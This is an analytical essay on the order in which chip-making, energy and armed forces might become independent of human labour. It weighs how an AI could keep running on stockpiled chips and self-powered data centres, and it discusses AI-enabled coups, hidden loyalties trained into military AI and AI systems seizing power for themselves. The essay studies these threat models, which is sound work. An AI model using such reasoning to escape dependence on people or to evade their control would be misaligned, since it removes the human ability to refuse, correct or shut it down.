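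These cases suggest that unwritten knowledge transfers within a few years when its owners want to share it and experts move with it, and much more slowly when outsiders have to rediscover it. Lee's thought experiment puts everyone in Samsung's position or a worse one, while Cotra's forecast assumes conditions more like Arizona's, with AI systems as the trainees. The experts might refuse to train their replacements, but their employers own the machines and most of the data.

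AI would take longest to recover chip-making knowledge if it had to rely on trial and error. An advanced wafer spends around three months in a fab, so an AI that learned only from finished chips would get about four rounds of results a year. It could learn much faster by trying thousands of settings in each round and taking measurements between steps, but some faults show up only in finished chips or after months of use.

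Heninger has another objection to the idea that AI could simply work things out. Most people's hands are physically capable of any manual skill, he points out, yet people still have to learn each one. Before an AI could safely do without people, it would have to test that it could perform every step of the supply chain, and people would notice. This is a good argument against a secret takeover, but a weaker one against Cotra's forecast, in which companies openly test AI on these jobs because they want to make more chips.

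### Living on existing chips

An AI that lost its suppliers would not have to make new chips at once, because it could keep running on existing ones while it learned to make more. One of Heninger's readers complained that Heninger had missed obvious ways like this to reduce the problem because he had not imagined being the AI and trying to solve it.

The time available depends on how old those chips are. The table assumes that every chip lasts exactly six years, the middle of Heninger's range, and compares a stock of constant size with one that had been doubling every year.

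| Years after chip-making stops | Chips still working, steady stock | Chips still working, stock that doubled yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 98% |
| 3 | 50% | 89% |
| 4 | 33% | 76% |
| 5 | 17% | 51% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% |

Fast growth before the break would help, because most of the chips would be nearly new. Real chips would fail at different ages, so some would survive beyond six years. Better software could also make up for lost hardware. If algorithms kept doubling in efficiency every year, as Davidson and Hadshar say they have done recently, then after five years half the chips would do 16 times as much work as the full set did at the start. But the efficiency gains might slow, because researchers have used ever more chips to find them.

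An AI willing to think more slowly could wait much longer. If it ran a tenth of its chips at a time and replaced them from the rest as they failed, the supply could in principle last 60 years. This assumes that chips don't deteriorate in storage and that pumps, cables and power supplies last as long or are easy to replace. Robots would also need working chips. Even if deterioration in storage cut the period to 20 or 30 years, it would be comparable to the decades that Lee thinks it might take to restart the fabs.

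Heninger's chip lifetime of five to seven years is therefore a poor guide to how long an AI could survive without new chips. An AI relying on its existing stock of chips would also not yet be self-sufficient by Cotra's definition. The reply shows that AI could survive a gap in chip production, but not that machines could make chips without people any sooner.

### Making simpler chips

AI might not need the most advanced chips. An industry that existed only to sustain AI could go back to an older technology that doesn't require EUV machines, the hardest product in the supply chain to make. It could also drop nearly all of today's products and technologies. In 2025 TSMC made 12,682 products using 305 distinct technologies, according to its *Letter to Shareholders*.

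Designers of self-copying factories have made similar choices. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes a later design for a lunar factory, by the roboticist Gregory Chirikjian, in which parts are made by pouring molten material into moulds. Castings can be used to make new moulds, which can make more castings. The NASA team had also planned to shape parts with lasers, but then the factory would have had to make lasers. Chirikjian gave up some precision so that the factory would need fewer kinds of machine.

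Older chips would do less computing for the same money. By Davidson and Hadshar's figure, the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years, so ten-year-old technology would provide about 1/32 as much, and twenty-year-old technology about 1/1,000. If algorithms doubled in efficiency every year, they would make up for the first loss in five years and the second in ten. Until then, the AI would have to build more chips, find more electricity to run them, or manage with less computing.

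A return to older chips might reduce the need for people less than one would expect because, as da Silva says, the fabs that make them tend to have older, less automated equipment. An automated industry would have to build new fabs that combined old circuits with modern handling systems, which nobody now has much reason to do. The chemicals would still have to be extremely pure. But the engineering knowledge is decades old and much more of it is in print, and more than one company can make the lithography machines.

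Making simpler chips is still the strongest of the four replies, because machines would have fewer things to learn to make and no new science would be needed. Whether chip-making comes last would then depend on what AI needs its chips for. It could easily be last if AI needed frontier performance, but the mines or the power lines might need people longer if AI needed only enough computing to run its factories and robots.

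### Biological and molecular machines

The most radical reply is that AI could abandon this hardware. Cotra thinks superintelligent systems in a data centre might direct people and robots in laboratory research to produce small, partly biological machines that copy themselves, perhaps even before robots could run today's industry. Davidson and Hadshar put such machines last, after robot factories, but say AI might develop them sooner.

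Living things show how much faster small machines might multiply. Some bacteria double within hours, but Davidson and Hadshar consider them too simple to go on to build complicated machines, so they compare future machines with animals that have brains, such as rats and fruit flies. Twenty doublings would turn one tonne into a million. This would take 20 years at one doubling a year, the initial pace they estimate for robots. It would take a little over two years at the rats' pace of six weeks per doubling, and two months at three days per doubling, which is closer to the flies' pace.

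Cells are also a natural example of closure. A bacterium makes all its own parts from simple chemicals, with no equivalent of ASML's 5,100 suppliers. But flies and rats don't build anything like an industrial economy. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that the machines might have instincts for when to stop copying themselves and start building, or might follow instructions from AI. To replace chip-making, they would also have to build chips or do the computing themselves. Brains show that cells can compute, but nobody knows how to run today's AI models on cells.

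Lee doesn't claim that this is impossible, but he suspects it would take a different approach to technology that might need decades to develop. He points out that aeroplanes are more sophisticated than birds in some ways, but nobody is close to building a machine that can land on a branch and is as energy-efficient as a bird. Knowing that nature has solved a problem may not help engineers much.

Scientists have argued about the more ambitious versions for decades. In the 1980s, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed that tiny machines could build objects by guiding reactive molecules into position one by one. The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley rejected this in Scientific American in 2001, arguing that such a machine's fingers would be too fat to control all the atoms involved in a reaction and too sticky to let go of the ones they held.

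Drexler replied that his machines would have no such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes, the structures that build proteins in cells, already assemble molecules precisely. In a published exchange of letters in 2003, Smalley answered that enzymes work in water and can't make materials such as steel or crystalline silicon. Drexler responded that he was proposing mechanical systems that would place molecules without relying on water or enzymes, and neither man persuaded the other.

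Smalley's argument is much stronger against dry machines that could build almost anything than against the partly biological ones Cotra describes, since living things already make machines of that kind. Even if Drexler was right about the physics, his argument doesn't show when such machines could be built. They matter to a forecast mainly because they would make the complexity of today's chip industry irrelevant. Anyone who sees a substantial chance of them within 20 years should be less confident that chip-making will be the last industry to need people.

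### What complexity implies about order and duration

The supply-chain argument is strongest as a claim about order. Someone could automate a fab while people still made its chemicals, spare parts and lithography machines, so the fab would become independent of human labour well before chip-making as a whole. Since robotics, energy and chip-making rely on one another, they would all pass the strict zero-people test at the same time, when machines took over the last essential job in any of them. That job would probably be in chip-making, because chip-making is so complex, but it could also be at a remote mine or on a power line.

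The argument is a much weaker guide to duration, because thousands of firms can automate at the same time. Suppose ASML's 5,100 suppliers each have the same chance of finishing in any given year, independently of the others, and take two years on average. Automating them one after another would take about 10,000 years. If they all work at once, the last will finish after about 18 years on average. With only 51 suppliers, it would take nine years, so having a hundred times as many suppliers only doubles the time.

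Both assumptions in this example could be wrong. If general-purpose robots and AI could do most of the jobs, as Cotra expects, many suppliers would automate at about the same time and the wait for the last one would be shorter. If a few suppliers had jobs that were unusually difficult to automate, or too little money at stake to attract engineers to the task, they could take decades longer than average. Some of the 5,100 suppliers probably provide things that an automated industry could do without, such as office furniture.

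Construction times don't settle the question either. dnhkng argues that AI will need the human chip industry for at least 10 to 20 years, citing three to five years to build a fab, two to three to approve a new chemical supplier and seven to ten to build a rare-earth processing plant. Most of that work could overlap. ASML took 17 years to develop EUV lithography, but it was inventing the technology, and a later builder could study working machines. The wait would last 20 years after AI and robots become capable only if the remaining knowledge were very hard to learn or its owners were unwilling to share it.

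## Where does energy come in the order?

An AI could run for years on stockpiled chips, but it would need a continuous supply of electricity because it cannot store years' worth. Una estimates that most of North America would lose power within a day if people vanished. The power would fail that quickly because plants depend on small, frequent jobs, such as pushing coal towards a bunker or answering an alarm. Machines could take over many of these jobs fairly soon, so the rapid failure does not show that energy would be among the last steps to become independent of human labour. Repairing power plants and lines will be harder to automate, and building new ones will be harder still.

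| Power source | Operating | Maintaining | Building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels and batteries | Watch output, usually from a distant office | Replace failed parts, clean panels, cut back plants | Drive posts, mount panels, lay cables |
| Gas | Start and adjust turbines, keep gas flowing | Inspect turbines, replace worn blades | Cast and machine turbines, build the plant |
| Nuclear | Watch the reactor around the clock | Refuel every 18 to 24 months, test and replace parts | Pour concrete and weld large structures for years |
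| Grid | Match supply to demand at every moment | Mend lines after storms, trim trees | Make transformers, put up lines |

### Operating the plants

Control-room operators do most of their work at a screen, so AI could learn it before robots become good at physical work. These jobs are also few. In spring 2020, New York's grid operator ran its control room with 37 employees who lived on site.

As a rough guide, a nuclear plant employs several hundred people and a large gas plant a few dozen, while many solar farms have nobody permanently on site. Most nuclear staff work away from the controls, guarding the site, testing equipment and planning repairs. How long a plant could run unattended probably depends more on its fuel supply than on the size of its staff. A reactor holds enough fuel for a year and a half or more, and a solar farm needs none, but a gas plant depends on wells, compressors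 and pipelines that have their own workers.

Regulators require licensed operators at nuclear reactors, so people may keep running them long after software could do the job. An AI that ran on nuclear power would then still depend on people by Cotra's definition, which counts only work that AI is already doing.

### Repairing them

Inspection is easier to automate than repair. Customers already buy four-legged robots to inspect industrial sites. A robot with a heat camera can find a failing connection in a substation, but a person still has to switch off the circuit and replace the part.

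Some repairs suit robots much better than others, because robots do worst on tasks they have not trained for. After a storm, line crews meet fallen trees, snapped poles and blocked roads in combinations nobody has seen before. A solar farm has many thousands of identical panels on identical mountings, usually on level ground. A robot that could replace one panel could replace nearly all of them, so solar farms could do without human repairers well before power lines could.

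Gas plants have a different problem, similar to the one in chip-making, because their turbine blades wear out and only a few firms can make new ones. Three manufacturers have received about 90% of orders for heavy-duty gas turbines since 2015, according to Argus Media. Noble, who manages gas turbine research at the American Electric Power Research Institute, says in *5-year waits and rising costs* that casting the parts and coating them against heat takes deep expertise, and that adding suppliers too quickly can shorten the parts' lives. A gas plant could therefore still depend on people at a foundry after it no longer needs workers on site.

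### Robots that build solar farms

Robots have also begun to do some of the building. AES, an American power company, developed a machine called Maximo that unpacks solar panels, places them on a steel tube and attaches them. The heise online article *Maximo robots install solar modules almost twice as fast as humans* reports that robots and technicians together built a 100-megawatt solar park at Bellefield in California.

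CleanTechnica's *More Solar Power 2x Faster With Maximo Robots* (2026) quotes results from AES, which owns the robots and supplied all the numbers quoted here. The robots placed more than one panel a minute, and crews installed up to 24 panels per person per hour, nearly double the usual rate in the region. These rates imply that two or three people worked with each robot. According to PV Tech's *You're going to see a lot more of these*, a builder can count on 400 to 500 panels a shift. AES told The Robot Report that a crew without robots installs 250 to 300 a day, lifting about 80 pounds for each panel in desert heat.

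It would not take many robots to do this job across the United States. In Robotics 24/7's *AES launches Maximo AI-enabled solar installation robot*, an AES executive says that American installers put up about 15,000 panels an hour. Even if that is an average over every hour of the year, about 800 robots working one shift a day could match it, compared with the four used at Bellefield.

But people still level the ground, drive posts, dig trenches, connect cables and test the result. If placing panels took a fifth of the labour on a site, doubling its speed would save only a tenth of the total. Machines already help with most of the other steps, though people usually drive them. The early Maximo needed a tractor to tow it.

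### A data centre with its own power

A large data centre with its own solar panels and batteries would not need most of the daily labour that runs a grid. Suppose it draws one gigawatt day and night, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Panels in a sunny desert produce roughly a quarter of their rated output on average, so it would need at least 4 gigawatts of them. Batteries waste some energy and winter days are short, so suppose the owner installs 6 gigawatts of panels, along with 16 gigawatt-hours of batteries to last through a long winter night.

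The table shows how many parts that would take and how many would fail each year. The sizes and failure rates are round guesses. Inverters convert the panels' direct current into the alternating current that most equipment uses.

| Part | Number needed | Share failing each year | Failures a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels, 500 watts each | 12 million | 1 in 1,000 | 12,000 |
| Battery containers, 5 megawatt-hours each | 3,200 | 1 in 15 | about 210 |
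| Inverters, 4 megawatts each | 1,500 | 1 in 12 | 125 |
| Large transformers, 300 megawatts each | 20 | 1 in 50 | one every two and a half years |

On an average day, about 33 panels would fail, along with one battery container or inverter. If each panel took two people an hour to replace and each container or inverter took 100 hours of work, about 30 full-time workers could do this work. A modest number of robots could replace them, although the data centre's cooling system would need repairs too.

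Without repairs, inverter failures would use up the spare solar capacity in a little under five years, and the batteries would fall short on winter nights before that. But the AI could reduce its power use by running fewer chips, while a hospital or a steel mill could not cut back so easily. After ten years, about half the batteries and two-fifths of the inverters would still work, enough to power roughly half the data centre. Most of its chips would be dead by then if they lasted only five to seven years, so at a site like this the chips would probably fail before the power supply did.

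The example leaves out weeks of cloud and rare accidents, such as a fire that spreads through the batteries. It also assumes that somebody built the site this way, whereas most data centres today draw on the grid. Heninger argues at AI Impacts that an AI would doom itself by killing everyone, and Cotra gives the example of power plants that people still maintain. Both have the grid in mind when they discuss whether AI could keep its power on. A few private sites with spare parts and repair robots would weaken their point a good deal, even if the rest of the grid still needed people.

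Keeping the site running indefinitely is harder, because it requires a supply of new spare parts. Inverters contain chips, though older and simpler ones than those that run AI, and making batteries requires mines and chemical plants. Energy could therefore be the first strand to reach adequacy over several years, but over several decades it would depend on much the same industries as everything else.

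Building new capacity takes far more labour than maintaining what exists. At AES's best rate, 250 people would need a year to place the 12 million panels, not counting the people who prepare the site, wire it or make the equipment. An industry that doubled every year would have to repeat all of that work each year for every gigawatt it already had.

### Why power would grow slowly

Binder considers energy supply the best single measure of an automated economy's size. In his model, energy is also the slowest to expand of the industries that matter most for growth. Electricity is already a large part of the economy, so there is little spare capacity elsewhere to redirect towards it, and power plants need a lot of equipment for each unit of output.

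According to Binder, the central result is that electricity output doubles in about four years and doubles again in the next two. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* gives its detailed figures for utilities, which in American statistics include gas and water supply as well as electricity. It counts the years from the day machines can do every job, and assumes that new equipment starts work at once and that people consume no more than they do today.

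| Output compared with today | Today's working hours | Emergency working |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| 4 times | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| 8 times | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

With realistic construction delays, the first doubling of output in the emergency case would take about four years instead of 2.4. If people also consumed half of output and each investment took six months to come into use, the first doubling would take 4.3 years and the second another 2.3. Even if the economy reinvested only 30% of its output and waited a year for new equipment, output would double in 6.7 years.

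The second doubling is faster because by then the economy has built up the industries that make machinery and metals. Binder suggests that the first could be faster than his model implies if industry shifts towards making machines before AI can do every job. Today's spending on data centres and the power to run them may be an early part of that shift.

### Growth without fossil fuels

These results assume that power plants keep burning fuel as they do now, which could not last through many doublings. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* estimates that people have already extracted about half of all recoverable oil. Doubling the world's stock of buildings and equipment with today's methods would take 700 billion to a trillion of the remaining 1.5 trillion barrels, and a fivefold increase would take more than remains. Gas would last until the economy was about eight to ten times its present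 size. Coal would last much longer, but burning that much would be catastrophic for the climate.

In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, Binder calculates how much slower growth would be if solar panels replaced fossil fuels. He compares industries by payback time, which is how long an industry's equipment takes to produce enough to replace itself, including everything its suppliers use. With today's mix of fuels, power generation has a payback time of about a month, about the same as machine tool production. In an all-electric economy run on solar panels, its payback time would be about 19 months, 20 times as long as that of machine tools. If construction delays are ignored, the fastest possible doubling time for the whole economy would rise from about 7 months to 17.

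Binder's essay describes the slower case as a doubling time closer to two years than one. The doubling time could be even longer, because batteries reduce growth substantially. When a reader of Part 1 objected that four hours of storage was far too little for reliable solar power, Binder agreed. The one-gigawatt data centre would need 16 hours of storage just to get through a winter night.

Better panels could change this. Most of a panel's material helps it survive 25 years outdoors. Binder sketches a thin panel that would last only one year and take much less energy to make. In about ten days, a system of such panels, with batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, would generate as much energy as it took to make. After allowing for the factories and the time to build them, he estimates the system could double about every 16 days. The design relies on perovskite cells, which nobody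 yet makes at a large scale, and Binder warns against taking the exact numbers too seriously.

Such panels would be excellent for growth, but if production stopped, nearly all would fail within a year. A site with ordinary panels could keep running at reduced capacity for a decade or more. A fast-growing automated industry might therefore be less able to survive an interruption than a slow-growing one.

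### Waiting for equipment

Buyers of power equipment already face long waits. The table uses figures from Noble, Argus Media, ColoradoBiz and Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026), which tracks American projects waiting for permission to connect to the grid.

| What the buyer needs | Typical wait | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Large gas turbine | More than 5 years | Noble |
| Small gas turbine | 18 to 36 months | Noble |
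| Transformer for a power plant | More than 160 weeks | ColoradoBiz |
| High-voltage circuit breaker | 125 weeks | ColoradoBiz |
| Grid connection in the United States | 4.8 years | Interconnection.fyi |
| Construction of a solar or wind farm | About 1 year | Argus Media |

These waits don't by themselves rule out a four-year doubling of all electricity, because most of a five-year wait for a turbine comes from earlier orders rather than the time needed to make it. GE Vernova, one of the three big makers, has a backlog of 116 gigawatts (Jaffe 2026, *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars*). That is nearly six years' work at 20 gigawatts a year, the rate it expected to reach in the third quarter of 2026.

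GE Vernova's expansion plans are a better test of Binder's model. The company aims to make 24 gigawatts a year in 2028 and 30 in 2030, according to Turbomachinery Magazine (2026). At that pace, its output would take about seven years to double. Output would need to grow much faster in Binder's economy, because total electricity output can double in four years only if yearly capacity additions rise steeply.

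Noble blames the waits on a shortage of castings, factory space and skilled workers, not on the turbine technology. Capable AI and robots would remove the shortage of workers, as Binder assumes, but they would not immediately supply more foundries. Manufacturers also have a reason to expand cautiously, because the collapse of a turbine boom in the dot-com era left them with more capacity than they could use. An investor who expected the economy to double every year would worry less about excess capacity.

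The current waits for turbines do not refute Binder's estimate, but they suggest that the years before full automation matter. If AI became able to do every job next year, customers would already have claimed most of the large turbines due by 2030. Many of those turbines will power data centres, so part of the backlog would supply AI anyway.

Solar power avoids the wait for turbines but not the wait for transformers. Demand for transformers that connect power plants to the grid rose by 274% between 2019 and 2025, according to pv magazine (2026). The one-gigawatt data centre would lose a large transformer every two and a half years, and a replacement might take more than three years to arrive. Its owner would therefore need to keep spares. An AI would also need them to keep running after its suppliers were gone.

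Part of the delay in connecting power projects to the grid is administrative. At the end of June 2026, American projects with 1,919 gigawatts of capacity were waiting to connect. In May, 353 projects left the queue because PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, had made them reapply under new rules. The median wait for projects that began operating fell from 5.5 years in 2025 to 4.8 years in the first half of 2026. AI could probably speed up the engineering studies that take up part of this time.

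Besides the paperwork, there is a physical shortage of grid capacity, which the International Energy Agency's *Electricity 2026* (2026) calls a critical bottleneck in many regions. Like Noble, the report is about growth. A new data centre may have to wait years for a connection, but the shortage does not threaten to switch off one that already has power. New lines also need land and permits along their whole length, and robots would not make landowners agree any sooner. An AI company that wanted to grow quickly would have good reason to build its own solar farm beside the data centre.

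## Would armed forces be automated before industry?

A data centre with its own solar farm and repair robots would no longer need the people who run the grid, but people with weapons could still seize or destroy it. Machines could do some military work without people well before they could run mines and chip factories. Armed forces are unlikely to be fully automated before industry, though, because they wear out and use up equipment very quickly, and people would have to repair and replace it until industry was automated too.

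The table divides military work into four parts.

| Part | What machines do now | What people still do | What full automation would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting and engaging targets | Recognise and follow targets, carry on if the radio link fails | Choose or approve most targets, steer most drones | Better software, plenty of drones, and permission |
| Command and planning | Sort intelligence, propose plans | Set aims, choose between plans, answer for the results | Better software, and leaders willing to rely on it |
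| Logistics and repair | Track supplies, plan routes | Drive, load, refuel and mend | General-purpose robots that can work in unfamiliar places |
| Arms production | Routine factory work, as in other industries | Set up and mend machines, supply materials and parts | Automated mines, materials and chip-making |

Selecting targets and planning operations mostly require perception and judgement, so they are the kind of thinking that many forecasters expect AI to automate before physical work such as repair. An army mechanic does much the same job as a civilian one, often in worse conditions and further from spare parts. A robot that could mend a lorry in a muddy field could also mend one in a garage, so industry could have such robots by the time armies did. Governments might buy the first ones a few years sooner, since they will pay more than a haulage firm to keep a person out of danger.

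Arms production can't be automated before industry because it is part of industry. A missile plant with no staff would still buy steel, explosives and chips from suppliers that employed people.

### Why weapons could come early

Drones avoid most of the problems that hold back humanoid robots. They have no fingers to wear out, and a drone built for one flight has to work only once. A factory robot that fails once in twenty attempts needs constant help, but an army may accept a cheap drone that often misses.

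Drones are also easy to make in large numbers. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made about 16 million in 2025, a thousand for every humanoid robot. That figure covers all drones, not only military ones. The war in Ukraine shows that military drones require little factory space. Makers of first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers by watching video from the drone's camera, started in small workshops and grew to produce more than two million a year.

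Denain and Rivière think that if demand jumped at the end of 2027, manufacturers could make 100 to 200 million drones a year by the end of 2030 without meeting a hard limit. They call 300 to 500 million ambitious but physically plausible. Propellers would probably run short first, but manufacturers can expand propeller production much more easily than production of the precision gears in a humanoid robot's joints.

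Drone output has so far grown more slowly than in those forecasts. World output doubled about every 33 months up to 2025. In Denain and Rivière's comparison of wartime industries, yearly growth in first-person-view drones rose only from 11% to 32%, far below the growth in tanks during the Second World War. Those rates are hard to reconcile with workshops reaching two million a year, but 32% is close to the growth rate for drones of all kinds, so the figure may describe the wider market more than Ukraine's. The forecasts give an idea of how soon an army could have enough machines to replace many of its soldiers, but they assume that people staff the factories, so such an army would still depend on workers.

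Military rivalry gives governments a reason to automate their armed forces quickly. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* cites an estimate that drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine. Pilots probably steered most of those drones, so the estimate shows what machines can do under human control. But a pilot cannot steer a drone once the enemy jams its radio link, which gives each side a reason to let its drones complete attacks on their own. If one side gains an advantage this way, the other has to do the same or find another response.

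The United States is reorganising its forces around this kind of weapon. In September 2026 the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer to speed up every service's adoption of drones and robots. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command should begin operating by October 2027.

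### What people still decide

The Pentagon classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised weapon can select targets itself while a person watches and can intervene. An autonomous weapon, once someone activates it, selects and engages targets without further human involvement.

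Weapons that arguably meet the last definition have existed for decades. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article in the American law and policy journal Just Security, gives the example of Israel's Harpy drone, which could find and attack enemy radars by itself in the early 1990s. Identifying a radar is much easier than telling a soldier from a civilian, because a radar's transmissions reveal what it is.

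More recent claims are difficult to verify. Ukrainian intelligence described the V2U, a Russian drone first used in February 2025, as autonomous, and it can reportedly choose and attack targets without an operator. A 2021 United Nations report described Turkish-made drones attacking retreating forces in Libya without a data link. Some analysts concluded that these drones were fully autonomous, but the manufacturer disputes this.

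More often, people still make decisions that the machine could technically make. When Ukraine used drones to strike airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025, operators selected the targets on their screens, although the drones could adjust their own flight paths if they lost the signal. The American company Anduril makes a drone that can carry out a whole mission alone, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve or abort each attack. Just Security found no reports that the United States had fielded fully autonomous offensive weapons, though the Pentagon has not directly ruled out doing so.

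The date of full military autonomy is unusually hard to forecast because an army may need only to change its orders to stop requiring an operator's approval for a weapon that can already work without it. A company that wants to replace technicians in a chip factory must buy robots and prove that they work.

American rules leave room for automating armed forces. Under the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American diplomats explained in 2016 that the wording was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the situation. The directive doesn't require a person to approve each shot. It also excludes unarmed vehicles and systems that aren't weapons, so it places no limit on robots that carry supplies or mend engines, which are delayed by engineering problems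 instead.

Governments have not agreed on anything stricter either. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, Australia's coalition partners have three different policies on human judgement. The United Nations had hoped for a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026, but governments still disagree about how to define them.

In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update its directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which contains the order, also calls for faster adoption of AI throughout the armed forces. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update, which was due in early September.

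The Pentagon's oversight of AI is thin. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress, surveyed officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The division that teaches those principles had filled three of its ten posts. Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage, but the answers don't suggest that internal rules would delay autonomy for long if commanders wanted it.

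Humans may lose control of military planning less noticeably than they lose control of targeting. According to Just Security, AI already automates or advises on decisions before and after weapons fire in the war in Iran. Scale AI describes a future in which AI agents act as commanders' teammates and propose courses of action. If a commander accepted nearly every proposal, a person would still formally be in charge, but the AI would in effect be doing the planning. The Pentagon's categories would not reflect this change because they classify weapons, not plans.

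### Why whole armies would come late

Cotra expects militaries to be entirely automated by the time AI production reaches supremacy, the stage at which removing people would raise output. In Planned Obsolescence, she places this "well past the point of barely self-sufficient AI". On that view, industry could run without people for some time before armies did.

Cotra's argument doesn't rule out earlier automation, though. An army could stop needing soldiers well before machines beat people at everything, just as a factory can replace a worker with a machine that is slightly worse but much cheaper. Her milestone is better evidence for when automated armies would be unavoidable than for when they would first be possible.

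Binder also puts industry before armies, but for economic reasons. An automated economy could outproduce any rival in every kind of weapon. It would need no defence workers and "ever fewer soldiers", so a country with a small population could field more firepower than a much larger one that still relied on human labour.

Davidson and MacAskill suggest in *When will AI transform the physical world?* that an economy twice the size of its rival's could have the equivalent of a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. The figure may come from the roughly 30 years an economy takes to double at 2.3% annual growth. But an industry that doubled by copying its existing factories, as in Binder's model, would have twice as many of today's weapons rather than weapons 30 years more advanced. It would gain a technological lead only if AI also sped up research.

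These arguments show that automated industry would produce very strong automated armies, but not that industry has to be automated first, since people can build drones that need no pilots.

A stronger reason to expect a delay is that much military work doesn't involve firing weapons. Suppose a unit keeps 1,000 drones in the air, with one pilot for each and 250 people to transport, charge and repair them. Software then lets one person supervise 20 drones.

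| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots or supervisors | 1,000 | 50 |
| Support staff | 250 | 250 |
| Total | 1,250 | 300 |
| Support staff as a share of the unit | 20% | 83% |

The unit now needs 300 people, about a quarter as many as before, and better targeting could remove at most 50 of them. The other 250 do the sort of work robots are worst at, in places that change from day to day. Using drones that never return would reduce the number because they need no repairs, but people would have to deliver more drones.

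The US Army plans autonomous formations for supply and engineering and wants uncrewed supply boats in fiscal year 2028, according to The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. These are only plans, and moving cargo by boat is one of the easier jobs to automate, because open water has few obstacles and people can load and unload the boat at each end.

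The services are also creating new careers for people who work with robots. Vincent reports that the team setting up the new command was due to give the services directions on these careers by early December 2026. If the number of people in these jobs rises almost as fast as the number of machines, the armed forces are changing what their people do more than they are reducing their need for people.

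### Soldiers can refuse orders

The order of the steps matters mainly because it affects who could prevent a seizure of power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that AI could let a small group take over a country by removing the group's need for many people to cooperate. Anyone who seizes power by force today needs soldiers to carry out orders and officials to keep the government running, and some of them may refuse. The coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 collapsed within three days, after commanders of elite units declined to storm the Russian parliament building.

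Machines might not refuse, because whoever controlled them could design them to obey one leader. Someone involved in their training could also give them a loyalty hidden from the officials who bought them.

Someone plotting a coup would need to automate only part of the army. Coups have often succeeded with a small part of the armed forces while the rest stayed in barracks. A few thousand autonomous weapons could therefore matter a great deal in a coup, even if they would make little difference in a war between large countries.

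Human soldiers are an unreliable safeguard. They have carried out many coups and obeyed many criminal orders. Engineers could in principle build machines that refused such orders more consistently than people do. The White House's June memorandum requires military AI to operate within the law, but the public text doesn't specify who would decide during a crisis that an order was unlawful. A machine that decided this itself would also be harder for its rightful commanders to control.

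If AI replaced soldiers, they could no longer refuse orders, but the companies that supply the AI might still refuse to let it be used. Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and the government blacklisted the company as a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*. The June memorandum goes further by directing agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system the armed forces depend on. The military has good reason to want this, since a supplier could otherwise switch off equipment during a battle, but it also removes one way for people outside the chain of command to stop a misuse of force.

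*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, by Nguyen and Horowitz at the Council on Foreign Relations, describes the memorandum as giving responsibility for military AI to the chain of command instead of outside regulators. This protects against careless officers and rogue suppliers, but much less against danger that comes from the top of the chain.

Legislatures can still intervene while these forces are being set up. The Senate would have to confirm the new command's head, and some of the powers Hegseth wants may need legislation. In December 2026, support in Congress looked uncertain, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. Congress could cut the weapons' funding once they were in service, but that would have no immediate effect during a coup.

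A reader of *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that the plotters would have to trust the AI to seize power for them, and could not easily use people to control it at the same time. Their attempt could therefore make it easy for AI systems to take power for themselves. The reader added that if the systems handed power back to the plotters, that would at least be evidence that the systems did what their users intended.

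### Who could still say no?

If armed forces could do without soldiers before industry could do without workers, AI would still depend on human labour, but human soldiers could no longer restrain the use of force. Mechanics, miners, power-plant staff and chip engineers could still stop work, which would eventually leave the automated forces short of fuel, spare parts and replacement machines.

Factory workers' leverage would act slowly. An army that used two million drones a year, about as many as Ukraine's makers produced, would take six months to exhaust a stockpile of one million. The threat of a strike could be decisive in a long war, but a coup needs far fewer weapons and may be over in days, so its leaders could win before a strike had much effect. They could then use the same weapons to force people back to work. Forced workers tend to work badly, and specialists who know how to adjust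 a particular machine can do a lot of harm by making deliberate mistakes. Even so, people have kept mines and factories running under brutal governments.

If industry were instead fully automated while soldiers were still human, strikes would lose their force and governments would no longer need to tax wages. Binder compares such states to those funded by oil revenue, whose rulers can often ignore their people. But soldiers could still have an immediate effect by refusing an order, or by occupying a data centre and cutting its power.

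| | Armies stop needing soldiers first | Industry stops needing workers first |
|---|---|---|
| Who could still refuse | Mechanics, miners, factory and power workers | Soldiers and police |
| How soon a refusal would have an effect | Weeks to years, as stocks run down | Hours or days |
| What could weaken their position | Stockpiles, and weapons used against strikers | Factories able to mass-produce autonomous weapons |
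| What would end it | Automation of the last essential job in industry | A decision to replace the soldiers |

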